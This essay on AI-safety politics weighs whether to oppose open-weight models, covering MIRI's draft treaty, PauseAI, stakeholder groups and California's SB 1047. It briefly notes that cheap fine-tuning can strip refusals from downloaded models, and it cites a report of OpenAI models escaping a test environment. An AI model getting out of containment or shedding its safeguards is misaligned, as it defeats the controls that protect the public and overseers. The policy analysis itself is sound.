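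Soares concedes that the evidence doesn't settle his disagreement with the drafter, because each could fit it to their existing beliefs. The drafter later helped him judge which endorsements would impress people in Washington, and said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" the drafter's model of what was acceptable there. But the drafter still wasn't sure that the bill should have been bolder, since bluntness that works in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

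A commenter asked Soares who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stronger. The AI companies and investors that lobbied against it surely wouldn't have. Soares answered that he had wanted a bill that named the extinction threat and dealt with it directly, not the same bill with a few more restrictions. He recalled telling the drafters that such a bill would be less likely to pass, but would do more for public debate and matter more if it did pass. He added that his memory could be distorted by hindsight bias.

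If Soares remembers correctly, he and the drafter disagreed less about votes than it first appears. Soares thinks a bill affects later politics even when it fails. He suspects that SB 1047 led people to think annual reports were an adequate response to the danger, and thinks one might also blame it for hardening Cruz, Vance and some leading Democrats against regulation.

If a blunt bill is worth 1 and has a 10% chance of passing, and a mild one is worth 0.5 and has a 30% chance, their expected values are 0.10 and 0.15, so the mild bill looks better. The blunt bill comes out ahead if its effect on public debate is worth over 0.05 more to later legislation than the mild bill's effect. Nobody has measured that effect for SB 1047, and Soares's account of it is a guess by someone who disliked the bill's approach from the start.

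### What MIRI's draft agreement would do to open models

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI drafted what an uncompromising position might look like as law in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The agreement would limit training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs.

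| Computation used in training | What the draft requires | What it means for open models |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval | Hobbyists can still train and fine-tune small models |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, who permit only listed methods | Developers need permission to train or fine-tune |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | The same approval for new models, and a ban on further training of finished ones | Nobody can heavily retrain a published model |
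| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | A ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine | Nobody can train a new general-purpose model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 |

None of the draft's fifteen articles specifically forbids publishing a model's weights. Its training limits would stop new open frontier models because they would stop all new frontier models. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, both open, were trained with about three and five times the computing power the draft allows, respectively.

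The draft also covers models that developers have already published. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above the 10²⁴ limit by mid-2025, and expected many of them to have openly released weights by the time an agreement came into force. They accept that nobody can stop people using those weights, but they think governments can prevent large modifications, because those need a lot of computing power. They therefore set a lower limit on further training of existing models. By their estimate, 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take roughly ten weeks to reach that limit.

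MIRI's draft would leave small modifications legal. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 million tokens therefore takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a two-thousandth of the reporting threshold. Someone could still download a model and train away its refusals. The draft is designed to prevent superintelligence, and it does little about criminals who misuse existing open models.

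The draft's research restrictions might upset open-source developers and academics more than its training limits do. The restrictions cover research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, more efficient chips, and ways to spread training across many locations outside monitored facilities. An international body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban. The draft forbids publishing, teaching, hosting or funding banned research. A university group could publish the weights of a small model, but it might commit an offence by explaining how it trained the model so cheaply.

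Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this is unpopular and that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They would do it because better algorithms would eventually make any limit on computation ineffective. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over two years and 10²² in a little over six. By then, 16 chips could train it in about a week without anyone's approval.

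MIRI cites American law on nuclear weapons as a precedent for its plan. That law treats some information as restricted from the moment someone creates it. MIRI also notes that the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government dropped its case against a magazine that wanted to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb. A civil-liberties lawyer could therefore object to MIRI's plan even if they didn't care about open weights.

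Scher and colleagues propose much milder measures for immediate use. One is to work with China on standards for open-weight models and for testing whether models help people make biological and other weapons of mass destruction. That is much closer to using the same tests for open and closed models than to opposing all open-weight frontier models.

### One demand for a movement

PauseAI's case for a single plain demand rests on politicians' fear of voters. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes imagine an expert from the lobbying group ControlAI giving a member of the European Parliament an excellent briefing on catastrophic risk. She believes it but does nothing, because acting would mean confronting a powerful industry and no voters are writing to her about AI. Da Rui and Fournes say this matches what they heard at their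 conference in Brussels, where the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with them but asked for more public support.

This politician is already convinced, so better arguments wouldn't help her. She needs to see that enough voters care about the issue and will remember it at the next election. PauseAI wants to organise those voters, while groups such as ControlAI and MIRI brief politicians and draft policy. da Rui and Fournes think a movement can't rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options", so PauseAI asks for a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, eventually backed by a binding treaty.

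They describe the pause as a means of preventing catastrophe and say they would back a better one if it appeared. They also claim that organised voters would help any serious safety policy, including policies that fall well short of a pause. An uncompromising public demand is therefore compatible with flexible negotiation, provided that different organisations do the two jobs.

The movement is still small. PauseAI had spent about $600,000 since 2023 and had groups in more than 15 countries, and its largest protest drew 300 people in London. Da Rui and Fournes were also asking for money when they wrote this. They argue that the organisation has to exist before a crisis suddenly draws people's attention, which is plausible but hard to test in advance. Their single demand is a pause, which would stop new frontier models whether or not developers planned to publish the weights, so supporters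 don't have to take a side on openness.

### Why some people would add open releases to the demand

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are published, so mistakes accumulate. If safety tests missed a serious danger in 2% of open frontier releases, the chance that at least one dangerous model would be permanently available after 20 releases would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A ban avoids this risk but gives up the benefits of all the harmless releases.

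That argument is weaker if only one country adopts the ban. If half of the 20 models come from places the law doesn't reach, the chance falls only to about 18%. Özcan and colleagues accept the danger but still prefer tests to a ban. They propose releasing models in tiers, with more openness for those that developers can show to be safe.

Mowshowitz's worry that developers would publish their weights to escape a law applies to some companies more than others. Publishing would be a strange choice for Anthropic or OpenAI, since they'd be giving away the product they sell. A company that already publishes its models, or makes its money from chips or cloud services, would lose much less. Such a company could even leave the hosting to a separate business.

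The loophole is a good reason not to exempt open models from a safety law, but common tests would close it without a ban.

A plain ban would also be easier to explain than a set of tests, and perhaps easier to enforce. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standards for when a developer should release an advanced model openly, so a law that relied on such standards would have to create them first. MIRI similarly prefers hard numbers in its draft. Its precedents include a 1974 treaty that capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, a limit that left less room for arguments about wording.

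But Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do. They chose to limit computation because, they say, nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. After training, developers can test the finished model before deciding whether to publish its weights, so a crude numerical limit is easier to justify for training than for release. A ban on open frontier models would also need a definition of "frontier", and what counts as frontier changes every few months.

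Finally, a high opening demand might leave more room to bargain. If legislators always settle for half of what advocates ask, a demand worth 1 produces a law worth 0.5, and a demand worth 0.6 produces one worth 0.3. The higher demand then does better on average as long as its chance of reaching a deal is more than 60% of the lower demand's chance. SB 1047 partly fits this account, since it began with modest requirements and legislators cut them anyway.

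This kind of bargaining conflicts with Soares's argument that people should ask for what they think is necessary. Someone who demands a ban on open weights while privately hoping for tests would deserve the suspicion that Soares warns about. Opponents may also organise against the opening demand and stay organised after advocates drop it.

MIRI avoids the problem by publishing its real goal together with smaller steps towards it. MIRI's summary of the draft starts with a promise by the United States and China not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then adds information exchanges, and only later limits on training. A legislator can support the early steps knowing what MIRI's goal is.

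### Does plain speaking require opposing open weights?

A clear position on AI risk doesn't require opposing open weights. Scott Alexander publicly warns of AI takeover without opposing them, and his position is as clear as a call for a ban would be. It also passes Soares's test, because he names what he thinks is the real problem.

Soares's examples suggest that most people in his camp shouldn't lead with opposition to open weights. The usual argument against open models is that criminals or terrorists will misuse them. When someone who mainly fears superintelligence starts with bioweapons, Soares considers that avoiding the subject. A campaign against open weights could be the same kind of avoidance, even if it sounds tough.

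In a comment summarising his post, Soares warned that talking about anything other than the central danger risks "making enemies of allies" who agree about the high stakes but disagree about how to handle the milder issues. A researcher who fears superintelligence and publishes open models is such an ally. Soares was criticising people who raise more respectable concerns instead of extinction, and he may not have had open weights in mind, but his reasoning applies to any secondary demand.

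A ban on open releases also looks more like regulatory capture than a pause does, because a pause would stop OpenAI and Anthropic from building their next models too. If Soares is right that Vance and others saw safety rules as protection for incumbents, a campaign against open weights would seem to confirm that view.

Some people also can't honestly make an uncompromising demand. Another commenter, speaking for those who put the chance of catastrophe nearer 25% than 90%, said that a movement to stop AI could make many possible futures much worse, so the commenter couldn't honestly call for a stop to development without saying what kind. Many safety researchers may be just as unsure about open weights, and if they follow Soares's advice, they'll say so.

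The advice works differently for people who think open release is central to the danger. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* begins with Anthropic's 2025 announcement that it couldn't rule out that its Opus 4 model would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. For someone who thinks millions could die once a model like that is freely available, opposing its release is a central issue. But as the title suggests, the argument applies only once models are capable enough that releasing them is too dangerous. It supports blanket opposition only for someone who thinks every new frontier model is already past that threshold.

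Open models could also undermine a slowdown. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* criticises *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast written as a story, because its slowdown ending leaves out what happens to existing open models. The post argues that these models may be much riskier during a slowdown. If closed developers pause and open ones don't, the open models will catch up, and the months of warning that Alexander relies on will disappear.

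MIRI's draft has a related weakness. Scher and colleagues say that governments must stop AI development before anyone trains a system that is dangerous just to run. After that, limits on training won't be enough, and governments will have to control how people use existing models, which requires more invasive monitoring. Their plan allows the open models already in circulation because, as of August 2025, existing models didn't obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Anyone who expects the next open frontier model to be able to do that has good reason to oppose its release, even if a bill loses some allies as a result.

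## What academics, open-source developers, civil-liberties groups and libertarians want

A bill loses an ally over a demand only if that ally might otherwise have supported the bill. Academics, open-source developers, civil-liberties groups and libertarians all tend to dislike restrictions on open weights, but for different reasons, some of which leave more room for compromise than others.

The best record of their views dates from early 2024, when the NTIA asked the public how the government should treat models with widely available weights. It received over 330 comments, according to the law firm Fenwick's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill* (2024). The comments are useful because the organisations were answering a general question rather than objecting to drafting mistakes in a particular bill. But they are old, so a group's polite reluctance to say no in 2024 is weaker evidence than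 what it wrote in 2026.

### Academics want access, and evidence of added risk

Writing as a Cornell professor, Artzi (2026) calls open models "a lifeline for academic research" in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a researcher who advised the Biden White House on technology, said in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so a law aimed only at Chinese models could hurt his work nearly as much as a general ban.

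Paid access to a closed model doesn't fully replace downloadable weights, because the company can withdraw it. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut foreign nationals off from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, recounts in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that Anthropic said it could comply in time only by disabling both models for everyone. Anyone halfway through an experiment on either model would have had to stop. A researcher who downloads a model can keep using the same version for as long as they need it.

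Academics also ask for evidence, and they have a particular kind in mind. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, urged the NTIA to consider marginal risk, meaning how much open models increase risk compared with closed models or with older tools such as search engines. If 30 in 100 untrained people could complete a dangerous laboratory step with a search engine, and 32 could with an open model, the model's marginal risk would be the extra 2 people, not all 32. (The numbers are invented.)

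The test puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction. In March 2024 Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) sent the Commerce Department a letter with nearly 50 signatories, including prominent computer scientists. They cited research from Stanford and Princeton that found limited evidence of new risks from open models (Mozilla, 2024). The NTIA came to a similar view that July and recommended gathering more evidence before restricting anything.

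That was a defensible conclusion about the models of early 2024. The test is harder to apply to later models, partly because the answer depends on what they are compared with. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, gave four outside organisations early access to its open model Inkling. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the testers found no abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models already allow. Comparing Inkling with a search engine would have been a much stricter test. For some risks, the testers compared safeguards rather than abilities, and found Inkling's not meaningfully weaker than those of existing open models.

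Comparing each release with the last one lets risk rise gradually. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a substantial one. If every new open model is allowed to be 5% riskier than the one before, total risk could double after about 15 releases (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.1), even though every developer passed the test.

A capability threshold avoids this problem because it stays fixed, but it could forbid models that would add little danger. Z.ai has already published the weights of GLM-5.3, which is very good at hacking. A threshold below that level would forbid an American open model of equal ability. Academics who care about marginal risk would call that pointless. A sponsor could compromise by using the threshold to decide which models need close examination, then comparing those models with what was available on a fixed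 date.

Researchers who worked on the problem in 2026 wanted better tests more than they wanted no rules. Casper and colleagues want developers to publish their evaluations and explain how they manage risk. They think developers have little incentive to do so, which is an argument for requiring it. A June 2026 article by Casper, cited in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), calls in its title for "proportional evaluation approaches" to open models.

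Some academics already collaborate with both camps. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) has co-authors from Stanford, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, as well as Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. They argue that publishing a model only partly determines who can use it, because people also need the hardware, the technical skill and a model that is useful for their purpose. A rule based on this idea could treat a model that runs on a laptop differently from one that needs a data centre, though agreeing on a law is harder than agreeing on a framework.

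Academics have a stake in the debate, since they get expensive models free and many have ties to the companies involved. Artzi, who discloses that he also works for Google DeepMind, thinks self-interest has distorted the debate on all sides. He sees some merit in the safety argument for closed models. Their safeguards can fail, he writes, but there is a difference between leaving a pistol on the table and locking it in a cabinet. He also asks who will pay to train open models, since volunteers can donate labour to a software project but can't donate a data centre. A law that protected open release wouldn't guarantee academics a supply of frontier models.

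### Open-source developers want duties they can meet

In 2023 Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, organised the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which gathered 1,821 signatures. The signatories admitted that people can abuse open models, but said the same was true of closed ones. They called the idea that only tight, proprietary control can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst", and argued that greater public access and scrutiny make technology safer.

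The signatories also supported regulation and wanted to help regulators monitor large AI systems. But they named no test, threshold or penalty, and acknowledged that they disagreed about how developers should manage and release open models. That vagueness helps explain why such different people signed. They included Amba Kak of AI Now, a research institute critical of the big technology companies, Yann LeCun, then at Meta, three people from the French AI company Mistral, and one from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The statement is good evidence that blanket opposition offends a broad range of people, but a sponsor can't use it to predict which of them would accept a compromise.

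Mozilla's president, Mark Surman (2026), has since explained its position in more detail in *Mozilla President*. His main concern is control. He thinks open models let governments and companies own the systems they depend on, and let outsiders inspect them. A bill that leaves frontier AI to a few companies would allow neither, however safe those companies were.

Krikorian (2026) also objects, in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, that a developer's power to revoke access comes from its contract with its customers, so it can't stop people who were never customers. He thinks those are the people the safety camp fears. He is right that an American company can't cut off someone who uses a Chinese open model. But some bad actors do become customers, and a company can find and close their accounts. Anthropic has disclosed that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, used about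 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

Krikorian also finds it notable that the loudest safety arguments arrived around the time open models became cheap enough to threaten closed companies, though he says this isn't evidence of a conspiracy. The timing looks less suspicious given his own article, which traces the fight to 2023, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Congress that advanced open-source AI was on a very dangerous path. More than a year later, in late 2024, open models still made up only 1% to 2% of usage, according to a study Surman cites.

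Mozilla's most useful statement for bill drafters is about closed models. After the government's order to Anthropic, Mozilla's Krikorian objected that officials had published no threshold and no evidence. He argued that a proper decision would need a stated threshold, written reasons, a way to contest it and independent checks. Those conditions would also work for open releases, although he didn't propose that. They would still let the government stop a model, as long as it followed rules that someone could challenge.

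Mozilla would also want duties to match what a developer can control, as it said in its letter on SB 1047 (Mozilla, 2024). EleutherAI and Hugging Face co-signed the letter, in which the signatories called themselves strong proponents of effective AI regulation. Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* (2026) makes the related argument that nobody can judge a model's safety without looking at the safeguards and software around it. This is sensible for a hospital's chatbot but less helpful for a model that anyone can download, because the person who downloads it chooses those safeguards and software. A regulator would have to consider the worst plausible setup as well as the one the developer intended.

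Mozilla's commercial interests are mixed. RTTNews' *Mozilla aims to bring openness and user control to the AI era* reports that Google, which sells closed models, is Mozilla's biggest source of revenue. Mozilla has also worked with Anthropic, whose Mythos Preview found 271 bugs that the Firefox team fixed in a single release. But Mozilla plans browser features that let people choose among AI models, and those features would be less valuable if there were few models.

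EleutherAI, a non-profit that researches and publishes language models, told the NTIA that restrictions on open weights have large downsides and comparatively little benefit, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*. EleutherAI also works on making open models safer. Its *Deep Ignorance* describes an attempt to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing the relevant documents before training. A model that never learned the material can't reveal it, even if fine-tuning undoes its trained refusals.

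If filtering training data works well enough, some open frontier models could pass tests designed for models without safeguards. But an attacker who already has the removed documents could train the model on them, and filtering probably suits biology better than hacking, because skill at finding security flaws comes from ordinary programming. Still, EleutherAI could help write a testing rule, while a blanket ban would make its research pointless.

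The Linux Foundation, which hosts many of the world's major open-source projects, looks harder to win over. In *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), it accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that AI needs rigorous testing and clear governance. But it wants policymakers to respond to specific, demonstrated harms with targeted measures, which would be too late for people who want to prevent a first catastrophic attack.

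Its main argument is that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. It cites the attack on Hugging Face, where the defenders couldn't use closed models to analyse what had happened and turned to open ones. This is a real benefit that a ban would reduce. But the example doesn't show that defenders gain more than attackers from every new open model, particularly in biology, where a software patch doesn't help.

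The Foundation also has close commercial ties to companies that benefit from open models. It joined the July 2026 industry letter and an alliance with Nvidia, which sells the chips people use to run them. Two months earlier, the Linux Foundation (2026) had announced that Nvidia would adopt its new model licence for four families of open models. These ties don't make its security argument wrong, but a sponsor has little reason to expect it to break with those partners over a bill they oppose.

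### Civil-liberties groups and the speech argument

Civil-liberties groups often side with open-source developers. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which litigates over digital rights, both signed the 2023 statement. These groups worry about who controls AI and about what powers the government will acquire in the name of safety. The signatories of the 2024 letter to the Commerce Department did not want national security agencies alone to develop and vet any policy on open models.

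They also asked the government to regulate uses of AI instead of the models themselves. This makes sense for discrimination in housing or lending, because a regulator can inspect the landlord or the bank. It works badly against a terrorist who runs a model at home and won't seek a regulator's approval. For the dangers that safety bills usually cover, the developer may be the only party a regulator can reach in time.

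Some of these groups would accept duties on developers. New America's Open Technology Institute (2024) recommended common requirements for responsible development at every degree of openness, which is close to testing open and closed models alike. It also asked the government to study marginal risk and specify the harms it had in mind. Public Knowledge (2024), a consumer-rights group, wanted officials to weigh marginal risks against the unique benefits of open models. CDT's letter called for better standards for testing and releasing open models. None of these groups rejected regulation as illegitimate, though their positions do not commit them to a particular bill.

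The objection most likely to stop a law in court is constitutional. American courts are very reluctant to let the government require permission to publish, a requirement lawyers call a prior restraint. If model weights count as speech, requiring a licence to publish them looks like a prior restraint.

The usual precedent is encryption. In the 1990s American export rules required Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, to get a licence before publishing an encryption program he had written, and he sued with EFF's help. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The ruling isn't binding, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case and the government loosened the rules before the court could decide again. But in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment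 protects source code. Mozilla's *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* cites the encryption controls as a warning against limiting open innovation.

Code can be speech and still be regulated. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. The judges accepted that code is speech but reasoned that the order targeted what the program did, not what it communicated.

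Weights may be closer to the DVD program than to Bernstein's source code. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, but training produces weights automatically, and nobody can read them in the ordinary sense. Researchers do, however, study weights to learn how models work and publish them to share results, so a judge could reasonably accept either comparison.

Even a judge who sided with the government on that question would probably ask whether the law restricts much more speech than it needs to. A blanket ban on open-weight frontier models is especially vulnerable to that objection, because it would forbid the release of models that tests show to be safe. A capability threshold is easier to defend because it ties the restriction to a specific danger. A duty to test a model and report the results is easier still to defend, since the developer can publish without anyone's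 permission, although companies might object to the government compelling them to speak.

The argument also has a statutory version, which matters more for presidents than for legislators because Congress can write around its own exemptions. Kristian Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, notes that the main American law on economic emergencies exempts informational materials. Courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok, and he thinks it would also protect a free model file. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld Congress's law forcing TikTok's sale, so national security can sometimes outweigh a speech claim. But that case was mainly about a foreign company's access to Americans' data, and a downloaded model need not send data to anyone.

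Who signs joint letters with these groups is weak evidence of how independent they are. Their donors would be better evidence. CDT's views also can't be taken as those of the ACLU or the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), two other groups that bring free-speech cases. A bill's sponsor would want to show each group the draft before assuming that a narrower rule satisfied it.

### Two kinds of libertarian

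Some free-market groups object mainly to rules that single out openness, while others object to nearly any rule that applies before someone causes harm. Only the first kind have much reason to negotiate over open weights.

The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) is relatively open to compromise. ICLE (2024) complained to the NTIA that debates about AI put too much emphasis on reducing risk, but it also suggested ways to regulate. It wanted officials to distinguish low-risk uses from high-risk ones, revise rules as they learn more, and set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision with some rules relaxed. A capability threshold that a regulator reviews every year would fit that approach better than a fixed ban.

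Stout, who also works at ICLE, is more sceptical and argues that a ban on open weights would give a few American companies a legally protected advantage. He would rather have closed companies police their own services, because they can see accounts, payments and patterns of use long before a regulator can. His examples are Moonshot's alleged copying of an Anthropic model and OpenAI's failure to keep its own models inside a test environment, which both involved security at closed companies.

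Better security at closed companies would help with copying and escapes, but it would do nothing about a criminal who downloads a model and runs it privately. Stout responds that cheap open models also help defenders, since a $200-a-month subscription can't protect billions of devices. He expects the companies to strengthen their security before legislation arrives, so he may not want a safety bill at all. But a bill requiring closed companies to secure their models would at least target the problem he describes.

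AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) offers terms that a market-minded legislator might accept. The essay argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. It especially objects to laws that exempt small models and then impose uncertain liability on everything above a limit, because a developer near the frontier can't tell how to comply. But it accepts that governments could, if necessary, require independent evaluations before release. Developers would share the findings with a body such as CAISI and document why they decided to release the model.

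That proposal would require a developer to write down its reasons, but it doesn't give the evaluator a veto when a test goes badly. Many safety advocates would consider a law useless if a developer could find that its model helps people make a pathogen, record the fact and publish anyway. The Manhattan Institute's plan goes a little further, because it would give companies antitrust protection only for models that pass, but a company could still decline the protection and publish.

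The Abundance Institute wants the government to punish concrete harms after they happen, so accepting pre-release tests would be a bigger concession for it than accepting any change to the treatment of open weights. Its approach works when the culprit can pay for the damage and fears having to, but a terrorist who kills thousands can't compensate the victims and may not expect to survive. Dropping one clause from a safety bill won't win the support of people who reject advance regulation on principle, though some might campaign against the bill less energetically.

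ICLE's position isn't evidence of the positions of Reason magazine, the R Street Institute or the Cato Institute, which are better known. All of these organisations depend on donations, so their donors' interests would also affect how far they could compromise.

### Whose support is winnable?

Mowshowitz is pessimistic about this kind of bargaining. On thezvi, he suggests that many open-source advocates want a complete exemption for open models, which he considers incompatible with a safety law, and won't be satisfied with less. Masnick, who dismissed Anthropic's denial that it wanted a ban, may be one of them.

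If open models can be catastrophically dangerous, no sponsor could grant that exemption. But several of the people and organisations above haven't asked for it. Krikorian accepts thresholds, the Open Technology Institute accepts common duties, and Casper wants evaluations. All three are willing to have developers tested or decisions reviewed. Their support is much less certain if the law lets someone forbid publication, which is the power many safety advocates want most.

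An organisation can also support effective regulation in principle and still object to every bill. The judgements in the last column are therefore estimates of who might negotiate, based on the terms these groups have stated.

| Group | Main objection | Rule it might accept | Is its support winnable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | They would lose models they can study and keep, without enough evidence of added risk | Proportionate tests with published results | Yes, in many cases |
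| Mozilla and EleutherAI | A few companies would control AI, and open developers would face duties they can't meet | Clear thresholds, written reasons, a right of appeal and achievable duties | Probably, if the bill contains no blanket ban |
| Linux Foundation | Defenders would lose useful tools | Targeted measures against demonstrated harms | Unlikely, though it might stay neutral |
| Civil-liberties groups such as CDT and EFF | The government would gain power over publication | Common testing and reporting duties, tied to specific harms | Possibly, but a licence to publish could bring a lawsuit |
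| Libertarians who object mainly to openness rules | Established companies would gain protection from competitors | Independent tests, regularly revised rules and security duties for closed companies | Some of them |
| Libertarians who reject nearly all advance regulation | The government would intervene before anyone had caused harm | Penalties after the fact | No |

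## California's SB 1047 in 2024: who opposed it and why

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Both houses of the legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The response to the bill shows how potential allies react when legislation applies the same tests to open and closed models. Because the bill didn't ban open-weight models, that response can't show directly whether opposing all of them loses allies.

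### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. The most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of that computing power, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The bill also covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered one, if this took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Whoever did the fine-tuning became the new model's developer, with all of a developer's duties. Someone who made a smaller change had no such duties.

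Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, write a safety plan, and publish a redacted copy of the plan. The plan had to explain how the developer would test the model, including for the effects of later modifications.

The bill required developers to test, before release, whether a model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm. Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or something similarly grave. It excluded harm caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which gave critics a limited version of the marginal-risk test they wanted. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer couldn't release the model. The bill also required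 developers to hire outside auditors every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

The attorney general could seek a civil penalty only if a violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. Courts could also award damages or order a developer to stop.

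These duties are harder to meet with open weights. The developer had to consider whether derivative models might cause critical harm, even though other people would make most of them after release. It also had to take reasonable care that people could trace harmful actions back to the model, which is difficult when someone runs it on a private machine.

Under SB 1047, a developer could have broken the law by recklessly releasing a model, because of what other people's versions of it might do. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) therefore oversimplifies when it describes liability as limited to models that developers "directly control". That limit applied to the final shutdown duty.

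Under the final definition, a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so a copy that a criminal altered for a few hundred dollars doesn't seem to have qualified. This gap was probably a drafting slip. Developers still had to test for the effects of cheap modifications and could be responsible if their original model materially enabled the harm.

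### The shutdown duty and the June amendments

Legislators amended the bill at least six times between May and August, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*. An early version required developers to be able to shut down a covered model and all its derivatives, which would have restricted open-weight models as a side effect. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM and a number of universities, objected in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that this requirement couldn't work for downloaded copies. The alliance accepted that the bill wasn't aimed at open source but thought it would freeze open AI at its 2024 level.

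That version also contained a "limited duty exemption" for developers who could give reasonable assurance that their model had no hazardous capabilities. They had to decide this before training the model and count capabilities that experts could bring out by fine-tuning it. The alliance objected to both conditions. Its objection to the timing is hard to answer, since nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, but its other objection is weaker, since any sensible test of an open model has to allow for fine-tuning.

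The alliance asked legislators to make the exemption workable, limit duties to cases where the developer has control, and add specific exceptions for open source.

By 5 June Wiener had narrowed the shutdown duty to computers that the developer or a data-centre operator controlled, and had excluded copies that people obtained under a standard licence. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, acknowledged "important steps in responding to the open-source community", but it still opposed the bill and found the exclusions hard to interpret.

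The free-market R Street Institute and its co-signatories also opposed the bill in their *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, which fits the early June version of the bill. They conceded that the bill wouldn't ban any existing open model, but called it "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier". They thought nobody could distribute software in the usual open way while facing civil and criminal liability for its misuse.

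Opponents also found a real flaw in the bill's $100 million cost threshold. Suppose a model costs $110 million to train and the price of computing falls by 30% a year. A competitor that trains an identical model six months later would pay about $92 million and would not be covered, although its model is just as dangerous. Open developers might have benefited most from this, since they usually trail the frontier by some months.

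The Assembly's privacy committee then rewrote much of the bill. The 20 June version no longer required developers to be able to shut down derivatives outside their control. An unmodified copy counted as a derivative, so this exemption seemed to cover downloaded copies too. In its analysis, the committee assured the open-source community that it could "rest easy".

Other changes in June made the bill stricter. The committee removed the exemption instead of fixing it, required outside audits, and replaced a weak instruction to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models with a clear prohibition.

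One of the remaining duties would make a developer responsible for the safety of copies of its model that other people had fine-tuned with up to almost a third of the original computing power. "It is not clear that this is possible," the committee's staff wrote, citing OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour starts to change after only 50 to 100 training examples. Their solution was to let a regulator revise the thresholds from 2027. This gave open developers no help before then and added uncertainty about what the thresholds would be afterwards.

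The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) still objected to the bill after the June rewrite. In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, the firm pointed out that the shutdown duty now applied to derivatives only if the developer controlled them, but applied to the covered model itself without that condition. This was a fair point, and the final bill includes the missing condition.

Other parts of the letter were wrong. The firm claimed that anyone who modified a covered model would be subject to the law, but the bill's definition of a developer excluded people who made small changes. The firm also named existing models, including Meta's Llama 3.1, that had passed 3 × 10²⁵ operations, but that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a covered model, and no covered model was yet known to exist.

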